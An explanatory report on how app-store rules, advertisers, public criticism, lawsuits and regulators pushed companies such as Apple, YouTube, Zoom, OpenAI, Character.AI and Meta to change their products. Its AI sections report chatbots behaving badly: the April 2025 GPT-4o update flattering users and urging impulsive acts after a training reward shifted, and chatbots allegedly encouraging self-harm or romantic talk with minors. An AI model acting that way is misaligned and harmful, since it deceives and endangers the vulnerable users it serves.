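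A school that buys an AI tutor could demand that the tutor discourage emotional dependence, and the supplier might agree without changing its consumer chatbot. Microsoft, Google and Zoom all offered their improved terms to organisations, and the only consumers known to have benefited directly were the guests in a Dutch university's Zoom meetings.

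## App-store rules, advertisers and public reputation

Makers of consumer apps may have no institutional buyer to satisfy, but they still depend on app stores to reach phones, on users who might leave, and often on advertisers for revenue.

### How Apple enforces its tracking rule

In April 2021 Apple released an iPhone update that required apps to ask permission before tracking people. Until then, an app could normally read the phone's advertising ID, a random number that was the same for every app on the phone. Advertising companies used it to connect what someone did in a shopping app with what the same person did in a game. Anyone who objected had to find the setting that turned this tracking off.

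Under the new rule, called App Tracking Transparency (ATT), an app can get the number only after the iPhone displays a pop-up that asks the user's permission. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros. An Apple engineer explains in the developer video *Explore App Tracking Transparency* that the app can't ask again unless the user deletes and reinstalls it. The app also can't withhold features from people who refuse.

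The zeros block only the advertising ID. The rule also prohibits companies from linking a user's data across different firms' apps by other means, such as a shared email address, without the user's consent. It bans fingerprinting, which recognises a phone from its combination of characteristics, even with consent. The phone can't easily prevent these practices, because apps need some of the same information to work and the linking can happen on a company's server. Apple relies instead on the threat of exclusion. Its *App Review Guidelines* let it stop selling an app that shares data without consent and expel the developer from its programme.

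That threat changed code before the update came out. In early April 2021 Apple began rejecting new versions of apps that contained software from Adjust, a company that measures the results of advertising. More than 50,000 apps used that software, according to AdExchanger's *Apple Is Rejecting Apps That Use Third-Party Code For Alleged Privacy Infractions*. Adjust then removed the code that read a phone's processor type, memory, charging status and battery level, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Rejecting App Updates That Defy iOS 14.5 App Tracking Transparency* (2021). Developers could fix their apps by installing the new version of Adjust's software. Apple didn't have to prove harm or wait for a court, and by rejecting some apps it got Adjust to change a component that thousands of others used.

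Apple still uses this penalty. In a March 2026 notice that appears on its developer forum as *Apple Rejection* (2026), it refused an app update from the American retailer Macy's because of fingerprinting code and warned that asking users for permission would not solve the problem. The notice suggests that five years of enforcement had not kept such code out of a major retailer's app.

### What happened to tracking

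Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, tested the rule on 1,685 iPhone apps from the UK store. They ran an old and an updated version of each app for 30 seconds without touching the screen, and recorded the data it sent. Of the old versions, 26% sent the advertising ID over the internet, while none of the new versions did so on a phone set to refuse tracking.

Most other tracking continued. The average app contained 3.7 tracking libraries (packages of outside code) before the rule and 3.6 after it. The number of tracking addresses an app contacted when opened rose from 4.0 to 4.7. More apps also sent details that could help fingerprint a phone. For example, the share that sent the phone's model rose from 60% to 75%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether developers were compensating for the lost ID or whether these practices would have grown anyway.

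Nine apps clearly circumvented the rule by obtaining a shared identifier that Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, generated on its own servers. Kollnig and colleagues reported this to Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February 2022, some of the apps were still retrieving the identifier, and others had added encryption that hid what they were sending. A test of about ten apps on newer iPhone software did not find the same behaviour, but it was too small to show that Apple had stopped it.

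Developers kept making iPhone apps after Apple restricted tracking. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, compared Apple's store with Google's over the 18 months around the change. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store at first, but the total soon recovered. Developers used slightly less advertising code and slightly more code for payments and logins, and reviews gave no sign that users found the apps worse. If developers made the same changes to their Android versions, the comparison would understate the effect.

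Advertising companies had predicted much greater harm. In *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, Kesler compared more than 580,000 iPhone apps with apps on Google's store and found only a small shift towards paid apps and in-app payments. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that, in a later version of that work, Apple's rule made apps 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, or about seven more apps in 10,000.

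The fall in use of the advertising ID has an unusually clear cause. British and EU law had required consent for this kind of tracking for years, but many apps had ignored the requirement. In April 2021, iPhones began returning zeros in place of the ID, and an app that received zeros had no ID to share. The GDPR may have encouraged Apple to write the rule, but the rule was effective because Apple controlled the phone.

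Apple also had less to lose than a social media company would have. PPC Land reports that Apple often takes a commission when users pay for apps but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue. A store owner might be much slower to restrict a practice that earned it money, such as encouraging children to buy virtual items in games.

### Labels that developers write themselves

Since December 2020, Apple has also required developers to publish a privacy label listing the data their app collects. Developers fill in the label themselves, and the phone does not restrict the app to collecting the data listed.

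Many privacy labels are false. In the study by Kollnig and colleagues, 22% of apps claimed to collect no data. Of those, 80% contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as they opened. Only three of the apps that made this claim were in the store's charts, so the most popular apps may have been more accurate. Some developers may have made false claims by mistake, since they often don't know what the outside code in their apps collects. *Lalaine* (2022), which compared labels with the code and data flows of 5,102 apps, warned that false labels could lead careful users to download apps that collect a lot of data.

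Developers have a commercial reason to under-report the data their apps collect. Earlier research summarised in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) found that few developers created privacy labels voluntarily, and that demand for an app fell when its developer disclosed collecting sensitive data. An honest developer can therefore lose customers to a dishonest one unless somebody checks the labels. American purchasing of accessible technology has the same weakness, because suppliers mostly assess their own products.

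Apple later made one kind of declaration enforceable. According to AdGuard's *Apple fights fingerprinting*, developers must list the internet addresses their apps use for tracking, and the phone blocks those addresses if the user refuses to be tracked. But the list comes from the developer, so the phone might not block an address the developer leaves out.

The February 2026 version of Apple's guidelines requires an app to get explicit permission before it shares personal data with an outside AI company. This newer rule is harder to enforce through the phone, because an app might send a conversation to the developer's own server, which could then pass it on without the phone detecting it.

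### Why competition authorities objected

ATT covers only data that a company combines with other companies' data or gives to a data broker. Apple can therefore use data from its own store and apps to choose adverts without showing the ATT pop-up. At first it didn't ask users about this. Since September 2021 it has used a separate prompt that calls the practice "personalised ads" instead of "tracking".

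France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its App Tracking Transparency rule. The authority accepted the rule's aim but objected to its design (Autorité de la concurrence, *Targeted advertising*). Apple's pop-up did not meet French consent law, so publishers had to show their own consent request as well. Users could refuse tracking in one step but had to agree to it twice, while Apple asked only once for consent to its own adverts. The French privacy regulator, the CNIL, advised that small changes could fix this without weakening the protection. Apple appealed, and the court had yet to rule on the substance in October 2026 (Gupta, 2025, *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*). Italy has also fined Apple €98.6 million (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*).

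Germany got Apple to agree to a new design and did not fine it. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view in 2025 that Apple might be favouring itself. Apple rejected this but made binding commitments in August 2026. It will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the German pop-up, and bring the wording and order of the options closer to those of its own prompt. Publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and will be able to combine the two consent requests into one. Poland obtained similar changes in October, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

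The German authority closed the case without finding an infringement, but ZAW (2026), the advertising industry's federation, said that the authority had confirmed the core of the federation's complaint and that affected companies now had grounds to claim damages. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects users to face longer and more complicated requests.

An experiment suggests that most of the protection from ATT comes from requiring apps to ask, rather than from the prompt's wording. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and the UK either the ATT prompt or one in the style of the prompt Apple uses for its own ads. Only 13% said they would agree to the ATT version, compared with 25% for the other, so three-quarters did not agree even with the friendlier wording. The ATT version also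 made people more likely to believe, wrongly, that agreeing would reveal their location. Two of the five authors work for Meta, which relies on this kind of data, and the participants were answering a survey rather than using a real app. But the researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the wording probably caused the difference in agreement.

The tracking rule can be good for privacy and also favour Apple, whose own store remains outside it. For *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, Leith (2026) recorded the traffic from one iPhone in Ireland. The store sent Apple a record of searches, taps and adverts viewed, along with identifiers for the user and device, and offered no way to opt out. Searches for gay dating or diabetes apps produced related adverts. Apple could have chosen these from the search alone, without a stored profile, but Leith objects that the user never agreed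 to this use of sensitive information.

### What advertisers obtained from YouTube

Most of YouTube's viewers pay nothing, so its main paying customers are advertisers. In February 2017 *The Times* of London reported that adverts for well-known brands were appearing on extremist videos. The British government, the *Guardian*, AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and many others withdrew their adverts over the next few weeks.

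Google responded in March by changing the default setting for advertisers so that adverts appeared only on videos that met a stricter standard. Advertisers got a protective default long before children did. In April YouTube stopped placing adverts on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In January 2018 it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year.

These changes protected brands, but a video without adverts could still reach every viewer it had reached before. They may have helped users indirectly by making extremist videos less profitable. That June, Google said it would put some inflammatory videos behind a warning and stop recommending them, which affected viewers more directly. Advertisers were not the only source of pressure for this change. It followed terrorist attacks in Manchester and London, and the British and French governments were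 threatening to make platforms legally liable for extremist material.

In February 2019 a YouTube user showed that people were leaving sexual comments under ordinary videos of children, and that the site's recommendations led viewers from one such video to the next. Disney, Nestlé and AT&T suspended their advertising. AT&T had returned only a month earlier, after nearly two years away. Within two weeks YouTube had switched off comments on tens of millions of videos and announced that it would do the same for most videos featuring young children. The timing suggests that advertisers and bad publicity caused the change. So does the choice of feature, since American campaigners' 2018 complaint to the FTC about YouTube concerned the collection of children's data, not comments.

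Removing this feature protected children, but YouTube's recommendations proved harder to change. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the system was still recommending home videos of children to people who had been watching sexual material. YouTube limited recommendations of videos that it thought put children at risk. It refused to stop recommending all videos of children, because recommendations brought the most traffic and creators depended on it. Advertisers can see what appears next to their adverts, but not why the system chose a video for a particular viewer.

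YouTube partly reversed its restrictions on small channels in November 2020, when it began showing adverts on some channels that were too small to join its revenue-sharing programme, and kept the money. By then it had better tools for judging whether individual videos were safe for brands, which would plausibly explain the change if the restrictions had always been meant to protect advertisers.

A boycott's power also depends on how many advertisers a company has. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at hate speech. Facebook had over nine million advertisers, and its revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. That September the large platforms agreed with an advertisers' alliance on common definitions of harmful content and tools to keep adverts away from it. These measures again dealt mainly with where adverts appeared.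 The alliance closed in August 2024, days after X, formerly Twitter, sued it over an alleged boycott, so advertisers may now find it harder to act together.

### Three companies under public criticism

Public criticism can change a product without any organised boycott. It rarely acts alone, as cases at Microsoft, Zoom and Instagram illustrate.

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through weaknesses in Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look at alternatives to the software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The company then stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 staff took training and searched for flaws. The next version of Windows for servers, released in 2003, generally did not install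 the web server software unless the customer chose it. In 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default.

In August 2002 the FTC settled a complaint about Microsoft's security claims for Passport, its login service, but the case did not cover Windows, and the American antitrust case against the company concerned competition. Large customers are a more likely second cause than regulators. The US Air Force, for example, publicly warned in 2002 that it would favour suppliers with more secure products. Reputation mattered here largely because buyers acted on it, and Microsoft's web server had a free and popular competitor, Apache.

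Microsoft's commitment later weakened. In 2014 it broke up the central group that had run the programme and moved the work into other divisions. After Chinese hackers read American officials' email in 2023, a US government review board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and that the company had drifted away from Gates's instruction. In 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave staff much the same instruction again.

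Zoom acted faster. At the start of the pandemic its daily meeting participants rose from 10 million in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, and strangers began breaking into lessons and shouting abuse. On 1 April the company paused work on new features for 90 days and moved its engineers to privacy and security. Within days it turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for free accounts. In June it planned to give only paying customers end-to-end encryption, which prevents even Zoom from seeing or hearing a call. It reversed that decision two weeks later after protests.

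New York's attorney general had written to Zoom with questions two days before the company froze product development, so reputation alone doesn't explain the freeze. New York City's schools stopped using Zoom a few days later, and the attorney general reached a settlement with the company in May. But no regulator had ordered the freeze, and a letter asking questions seems too weak to explain it. Zoom's fear of losing its new customers probably mattered more, even though the number of users was still rising.

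Zoom responded most strongly to problems that users could see, such as intruders in meetings. Users can rarely tell how long a company keeps data about a call, and Zoom dealt with the less visible risks that Privacy Company found in 2021 only after Dutch universities negotiated over them.

Instagram Kids was a planned version of the app for children under 13. On 14 September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Thirteen days later, Instagram paused the project. The leak explains the timing, but the company was also under legal and political pressure. In May, 44 attorneys general had asked it to abandon the plan, and a Senate hearing on the research was three days away when Instagram paused the project.

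Instagram also gave up less by pausing than it would have by changing its existing app. The new product had no users to lose, and Instagram continued to defend the idea. Children under 13 who had lied about their age could still use the main app. For teenagers already on Instagram, the same announcement offered supervision tools for parents but no changes to the feed.

### What scandals cost a company

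Share prices usually fall only slightly after bad news about security and privacy. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that companies lost about 0.6% of their market value on average when they disclosed that they had exposed personal data, and that the effect soon faded. For a company worth $500 billion, 0.6% is $3 billion, which is more than most privacy fines. But such a small fall is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading, so managers may not learn much from it.

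*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) gives some support to the idea that reputation works best where customers can switch. When flaws in commercial software were announced, the makers' stock prices also fell, by about 0.6% on average. They fell more if the company was small, faced strong competition or had no fix ready. These falls reflect investors' expectations and don't measure how many customers left.

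Users' anger at a company can be a poor predictor of how many will leave, as Facebook's experience in 2018 shows. In March, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in ten days but recovered by mid-May. In a Pew survey that summer, 26% of American adults who used Facebook said they had deleted its app from their phone in the past year. Yet Facebook had 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada in both the first and second quarters. In Europe the number fell from 282 million to 279 million, which Facebook attributed to the GDPR. Some people who deleted the app probably reinstalled it or used the website, and new users replaced some of those who left.

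Most of Facebook's users were unaware of the defect, since nobody can see an outside company copying their data. It was also hard for them to leave, because their friends and photos were on the service. OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic model in 2025 is closer to Zoom's case, because users could see the flattery in the replies.

A messaging app is easier to replace, at least partly, because people can install a second one without deleting the first. In January 2021 WhatsApp told its users to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February or lose access. Many believed, wrongly, that Facebook would be able to read their private messages. Telegram, a rival, said it had gained 25 million users in 72 hours. On 15 January WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May, and it later dropped its threat to restrict the accounts of people who refused. Turkey's competition authority had opened an investigation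 four days before the postponement, but WhatsApp delayed the policy worldwide, so the loss of users to rivals probably mattered more. Switching won users more time and better treatment if they refused, but WhatsApp kept the policy itself.

Users can also see a change to their feed and object to it without winning a lasting reversal. In July 2022 Instagram was testing full-screen videos and recommending more posts from accounts users didn't follow. After widespread complaints, including from celebrities, Adam Mosseri ended the test and reduced the number of recommended posts, but he described the reduction as temporary. A day earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had told investors that he expected the share of recommended posts to more than double by the end of 2023.

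## What has moved AI chatbot companies so far

ChatGPT's users were more successful than Instagram's. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained within days. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

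The fault lay in how OpenAI had trained the model. In one stage of training, the company rates the model's replies to prompts using several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply, among other things. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

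An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 5, while users rate them 4 and 9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total score and user ratings make up the rest, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If each makes up half, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6, even though nobody at the company has asked for flattery.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch the problem. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' ratings.

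Complaints are by far the most likely reason OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT. It did so within days, four months before the first prominent lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's suicide. Users could see the flattery, and OpenAI had the previous version ready to restore.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI went on to promise that it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" in the feedback it uses for training, test for sycophancy before launches, and let bad behaviour block a release. These promises concern the training objective itself, though satisfaction is only a proxy for wellbeing, and outsiders can't see how heavily OpenAI weights it.

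Restoring the earlier version left open whether that version was safe. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents later sued OpenAI, had died two weeks before the update. Fortune (2025) reports that later lawsuits accused OpenAI of originally releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Users had objected to a sudden increase in flattery, which is easier to notice than a level they are used to.

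Users pushed in the other direction that August. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic and less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. People complained that the new model seemed "muted" and "emotionless", and the company changed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). The change may not have harmed users, since a model can be warmer without flattering them more. But it shows that a company can't rely on users' complaints to learn what is good for them.

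### Character.AI and the end of teenage chat

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. TIME reported in November 2025 that the service had more than 6 million daily users, who spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on it. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

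| Date | Outside pressure | Change at Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | New limits on sexual conversations with minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Separate AI model for under-18s |
| May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's case proceed | |
| September 2025 | More families sue; federal regulators demand information | |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts a chatbot law, SB 243 | |
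| 28 October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Announces end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 25 November 2025 | | Date set for the ban to take full effect |
| January 2026 | Families agree in principle to settle | |

Character.AI made its first change on the same day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. New safeguards take longer than a day to design and test, so the company had probably been preparing them already. It may have expected the suit or been responding to the boy's death.

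Character.AI's 2025 ban was a much larger step. The company said it was the right thing to do "given the questions that have been raised" about teenagers and chatbots, The American Bazaar reported. It also cited inquiries from regulators, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, played down the outside pressure in interviews. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg reported that he thought the company would eventually have done this anyway. He told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the legal cases, and cited new research on the effects of long conversations, including work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy.

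Anand may be sincere that the company would "eventually" have acted, but that doesn't explain why it acted in October 2025. It had spent much of the previous year building a separate service for teenagers, with its own model and a narrower choice of characters. It gave up that service's main feature soon after a run of lawsuits, an official inquiry and a new state law. According to the Revolving Door Project, Garcia told CNBC that the changes came "three years too late" and doubted that good corporate citizenship explained them.

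The dates don't show which of these pressures mattered most. The Senate bill is the weakest candidate because it appeared only a day before the announcement, although the company may have known it was coming. The lawsuits had the most time to influence the company. After a judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case, the company also faced discovery and perhaps a jury.

The settlement came ten weeks after the announcement, so it can't have caused the ban, though settlement talks might have. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed no terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The families had also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a $2.7 billion deal. If the settlement includes design duties, outsiders can't check whether the company meets them.

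That secrecy matters because Anand has not promised to keep the ban. He told TIME that he expected to bring back typed conversations once the technology allowed better safeguards. He also accepted that some users would leave. He supported the Senate bill because he worried that teenagers would otherwise move to less careful competitors. Meta made the same argument about time limits on Instagram.

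### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his death. They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

OpenAI responded the same day with *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training was meant to prevent. OpenAI also said that parental controls would come soon, and that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to write about the subject sooner than planned.

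A week later OpenAI promised the controls within a month, while *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described the wider work as already under way. OpenAI released the controls in September. On 16 September it announced that it was building software to estimate whether a user was under 18. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee the same day, five days after federal regulators opened their inquiry.

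The suit therefore seems to have sped up the parental controls, though it is less clear that it prompted them. OpenAI's claim that work had already begun is plausible, since it had added reminders to take breaks before the suit and had released GPT-5 almost three weeks before it. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5 gave unsatisfactory replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. But the company published no launch date for parental controls until a week after the Raines sued.

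OpenAI denied responsibility in court. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). That claim about referrals might help OpenAI's defence, but it also shows the limits of hotline referrals as a safeguard, because a product that repeats the same advice 100 times and then continues the conversation has not changed its response to a user who ignores it.

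More families sued in November 2025, when two legal groups brought cases for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 13 cases so they could share discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that by the end of February the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they would file more.

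These cases have moved slowly. In August 2026 a judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). So OpenAI made its main changes for teenagers without a verdict against it in the coordinated cases, under pressure from the prospect of one and from the publicity.

That prospect grew on October 14, when eight states, including Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska, brought separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These suits came too late to explain the protections OpenAI had already released, but they give the company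 a reason to keep them.

OpenAI's broadest change for teenagers came on 18 August 2026, twelve days after the New Mexico judgment against Meta. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically moves users into a separate version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. Its rules for under-18s say that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The announcement mentions no lawsuit or law. OpenAI had been preparing age prediction for nearly a year, so the verdicts against Meta could at most have affected the later stages.

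### Meta's leaked guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document setting out what its chatbots could say. The guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Reuters that the examples were wrong and that it had removed them. Questions from Reuters had prompted Meta to change the document before readers or regulators knew it existed.

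Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the story appeared. By early September, Meta was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance with teenagers, and was referring teenagers to expert resources instead, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots*. In October, Meta announced controls that would let parents block their children from talking to AI characters or see summaries of those conversations.

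Meta then went further in January 2026, shortly before New Mexico's case reached a jury, when it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use its general assistant.

The leak is the best explanation for the first changes, because Meta had approved the permissive rules itself and they became a problem for the company only when outsiders read them. It accounts well for the restriction on romantic conversations, but the restriction on conversations about suicide may owe as much to the Raine suit. That suit concerned self-harm, which the passages about romance did not cover, and it came after the leak but before the new restrictions.

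The New Mexico judge later made the restriction on romantic conversations mandatory in his state. As with hidden like counts, the company had adopted a version of the rule before a court required it.

### Questions from Washington and a law from California

The official inquiry that Character.AI cited came from the FTC. On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affected children. It asked how the companies tested for harm, limited children's use and made money from engagement.

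The FTC can use this kind of order to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The order required no product changes, but the companies had to describe their safeguards to an agency that could later sue them, so they had reason to improve those safeguards before answering. Ireland's regulator may have influenced Instagram in a similar way by sending it a draft decision.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. For minors, companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI, give regular reminders to take a break, and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

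SB 243 also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and ask a court to order the company to comply. This could make some cases much simpler. Garcia's lawyers had to argue that a chatbot's design was defective, which experts can dispute for years. A plaintiff under SB 243 can point to a missing reminder, as noyb did with missing "reject" buttons, but must still show that the violation caused an injury.

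SB 243 requires much less than Character.AI did. A company could comply with a notice, a timer, a filter and a hotline number, and still let a 14-year-old keep chatting. Compliance therefore can't explain why Character.AI removed teenage chat altogether. A cautious company might still have decided that removing it was safer than risking $1,000 for each violation. California's legislators were also considering stricter rules, which made SB 243 look like a first step.

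ChatGPT already referred people to hotlines and suggested breaks before the governor signed the law. OpenAI may have been anticipating it, since the bill had been public since early 2025. More likely, legislators required safeguards that the largest companies could already provide, in which case the law would mainly affect smaller companies and any company tempted to remove its safeguards.

### Gaps in British and European law

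Wood's second study found no clear cause for AI companies' recent safety changes. Posos Devrani reports that Wood suggested American court cases about child suicides and passed or proposed state legislation may have contributed. The LSE summary of the study is slightly more confident about regulation, describing it as "likely to be driving" new measures on a range of services that includes AI platforms. It also warns that companies often set their own standards where the law has gaps.

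Those gaps are one reason to look to America for the cause. The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users encounter content from other users, and a private conversation with a chatbot is neither. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* distinguishes chatbots built into social media or search from standalone ones, and notes that some standalone chatbots let users create their own characters. If users can share those characters, the service is more like social media and the Act is more likely to apply. The law could therefore cover one teenager's conversation with a chatbot but not another teenager's almost identical one.

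Ofcom treats AI tools that can generate pornography as covered and requires strong age checks for them. But that rule is about content, so it would not apply to a chatbot that made a lonely child dependent on it without ever mentioning sex.

EU law had a similar problem. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) wrote in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* that freestanding chatbots were in a "regulatory grey zone" under the Digital Services Act. A month later, according to Brandstätter (2025), the Commission was considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a search engine, which would bring stricter duties to assess risk. Posos Devrani adds that the EU's AI Act does not presume a system is high-risk just because children are likely to use it, and that the UK's ICO has not updated the Children's Code for AI.

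In February 2026 the British government moved to speed up online safety reforms because of the risks from AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Three months later, Wood was still recommending that Parliament extend the Online Safety Act to cover chatbots explicitly.

Some European law did apply to chatbots, however. The GDPR covers any chatbot that processes personal data about people in the EU. In March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it after adding a step asking users to confirm their age and a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. The order was specific and the withdrawal was confined to Italy, so there is little doubt that the order was the cause. But asking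 users to declare their age is a weak check, and the rest of the dispute was more about data than users' wellbeing.

### What Australia's regulator obtained

Australia's online safety rules explicitly cover companion chatbots. On 16 October 2025 the regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to Character.AI and three smaller companies (Chai, Chub AI and Nomi) asking how they protected children. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports their answers for July to September 2025, which eSafety did not check independently.

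Of the four companies, Character.AI had done the most. It had a separate model for under-18s, filters on all its relevant models and 37 people working on safety. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff, and Chub AI did nothing to detect users' messages about self-harm. Character.AI also faced the best-known lawsuits and was the only one of the four in the FTC inquiry. This fits the idea that American pressure produced its safeguards, but it was also the largest of the four and could afford them more easily than a company like Nomi, which had only seven staff.

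None of the four companies had robust age checks at that point. After the notices, Nomi and Character.AI reported improvements to theirs. Chai said that by 8 March 2026 it no longer offered free access in Australia. Strict new rules on age-restricted material took effect there the next day, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. The timing and location suggest that Chai was responding to these rules, though requiring a subscription is an indirect way to keep children out.

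Chub AI left Australia on 1 October 2025, after eSafety had raised its expectations with the company but before the formal notice. Until then, it showed Australians who looked for certain characters a message recommending a VPN, software that can disguise a user's location. Withdrawal removes the product only for people who obey the block, and it adds no protection for anyone who gets round it.

Even Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s seems to have been applied unevenly. eSafety's public guide dates the ban to 25 November 2025, but the Australian regulator's later findings say that the company removed open-ended chat for Australian children in early 2026. The company also introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026. Until then, the ban may have had little effect on children who had claimed to be adults.

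### Who may use a chatbot, and what it learns to do

Most of these changes were defaults, tools or restrictions on who could use a feature. The table rates the depth of the main changes on the scale used for social media and lists the pressure that the evidence best supports as the cause of each.

| Change | Depth | Best-supported pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Objective | Users' complaints |
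| Character.AI's separate model for under-18s, December 2024 | Default, with some retraining | Lawsuits |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, late 2025 | Removal, for one age group | Lawsuits and regulators together |
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | User tool | Raine lawsuit, at least for the timing |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Default | Unclear |
| Meta rewrites its chatbot guidelines, August 2025 | Document | Press inquiry |
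| Meta restricts topics for teenagers, by September 2025 | Default | Leak, probably with the Raine lawsuit |
| Meta suspends AI characters for teenagers, January 2026 | Removal, for one age group | Unclear; a trial was approaching |

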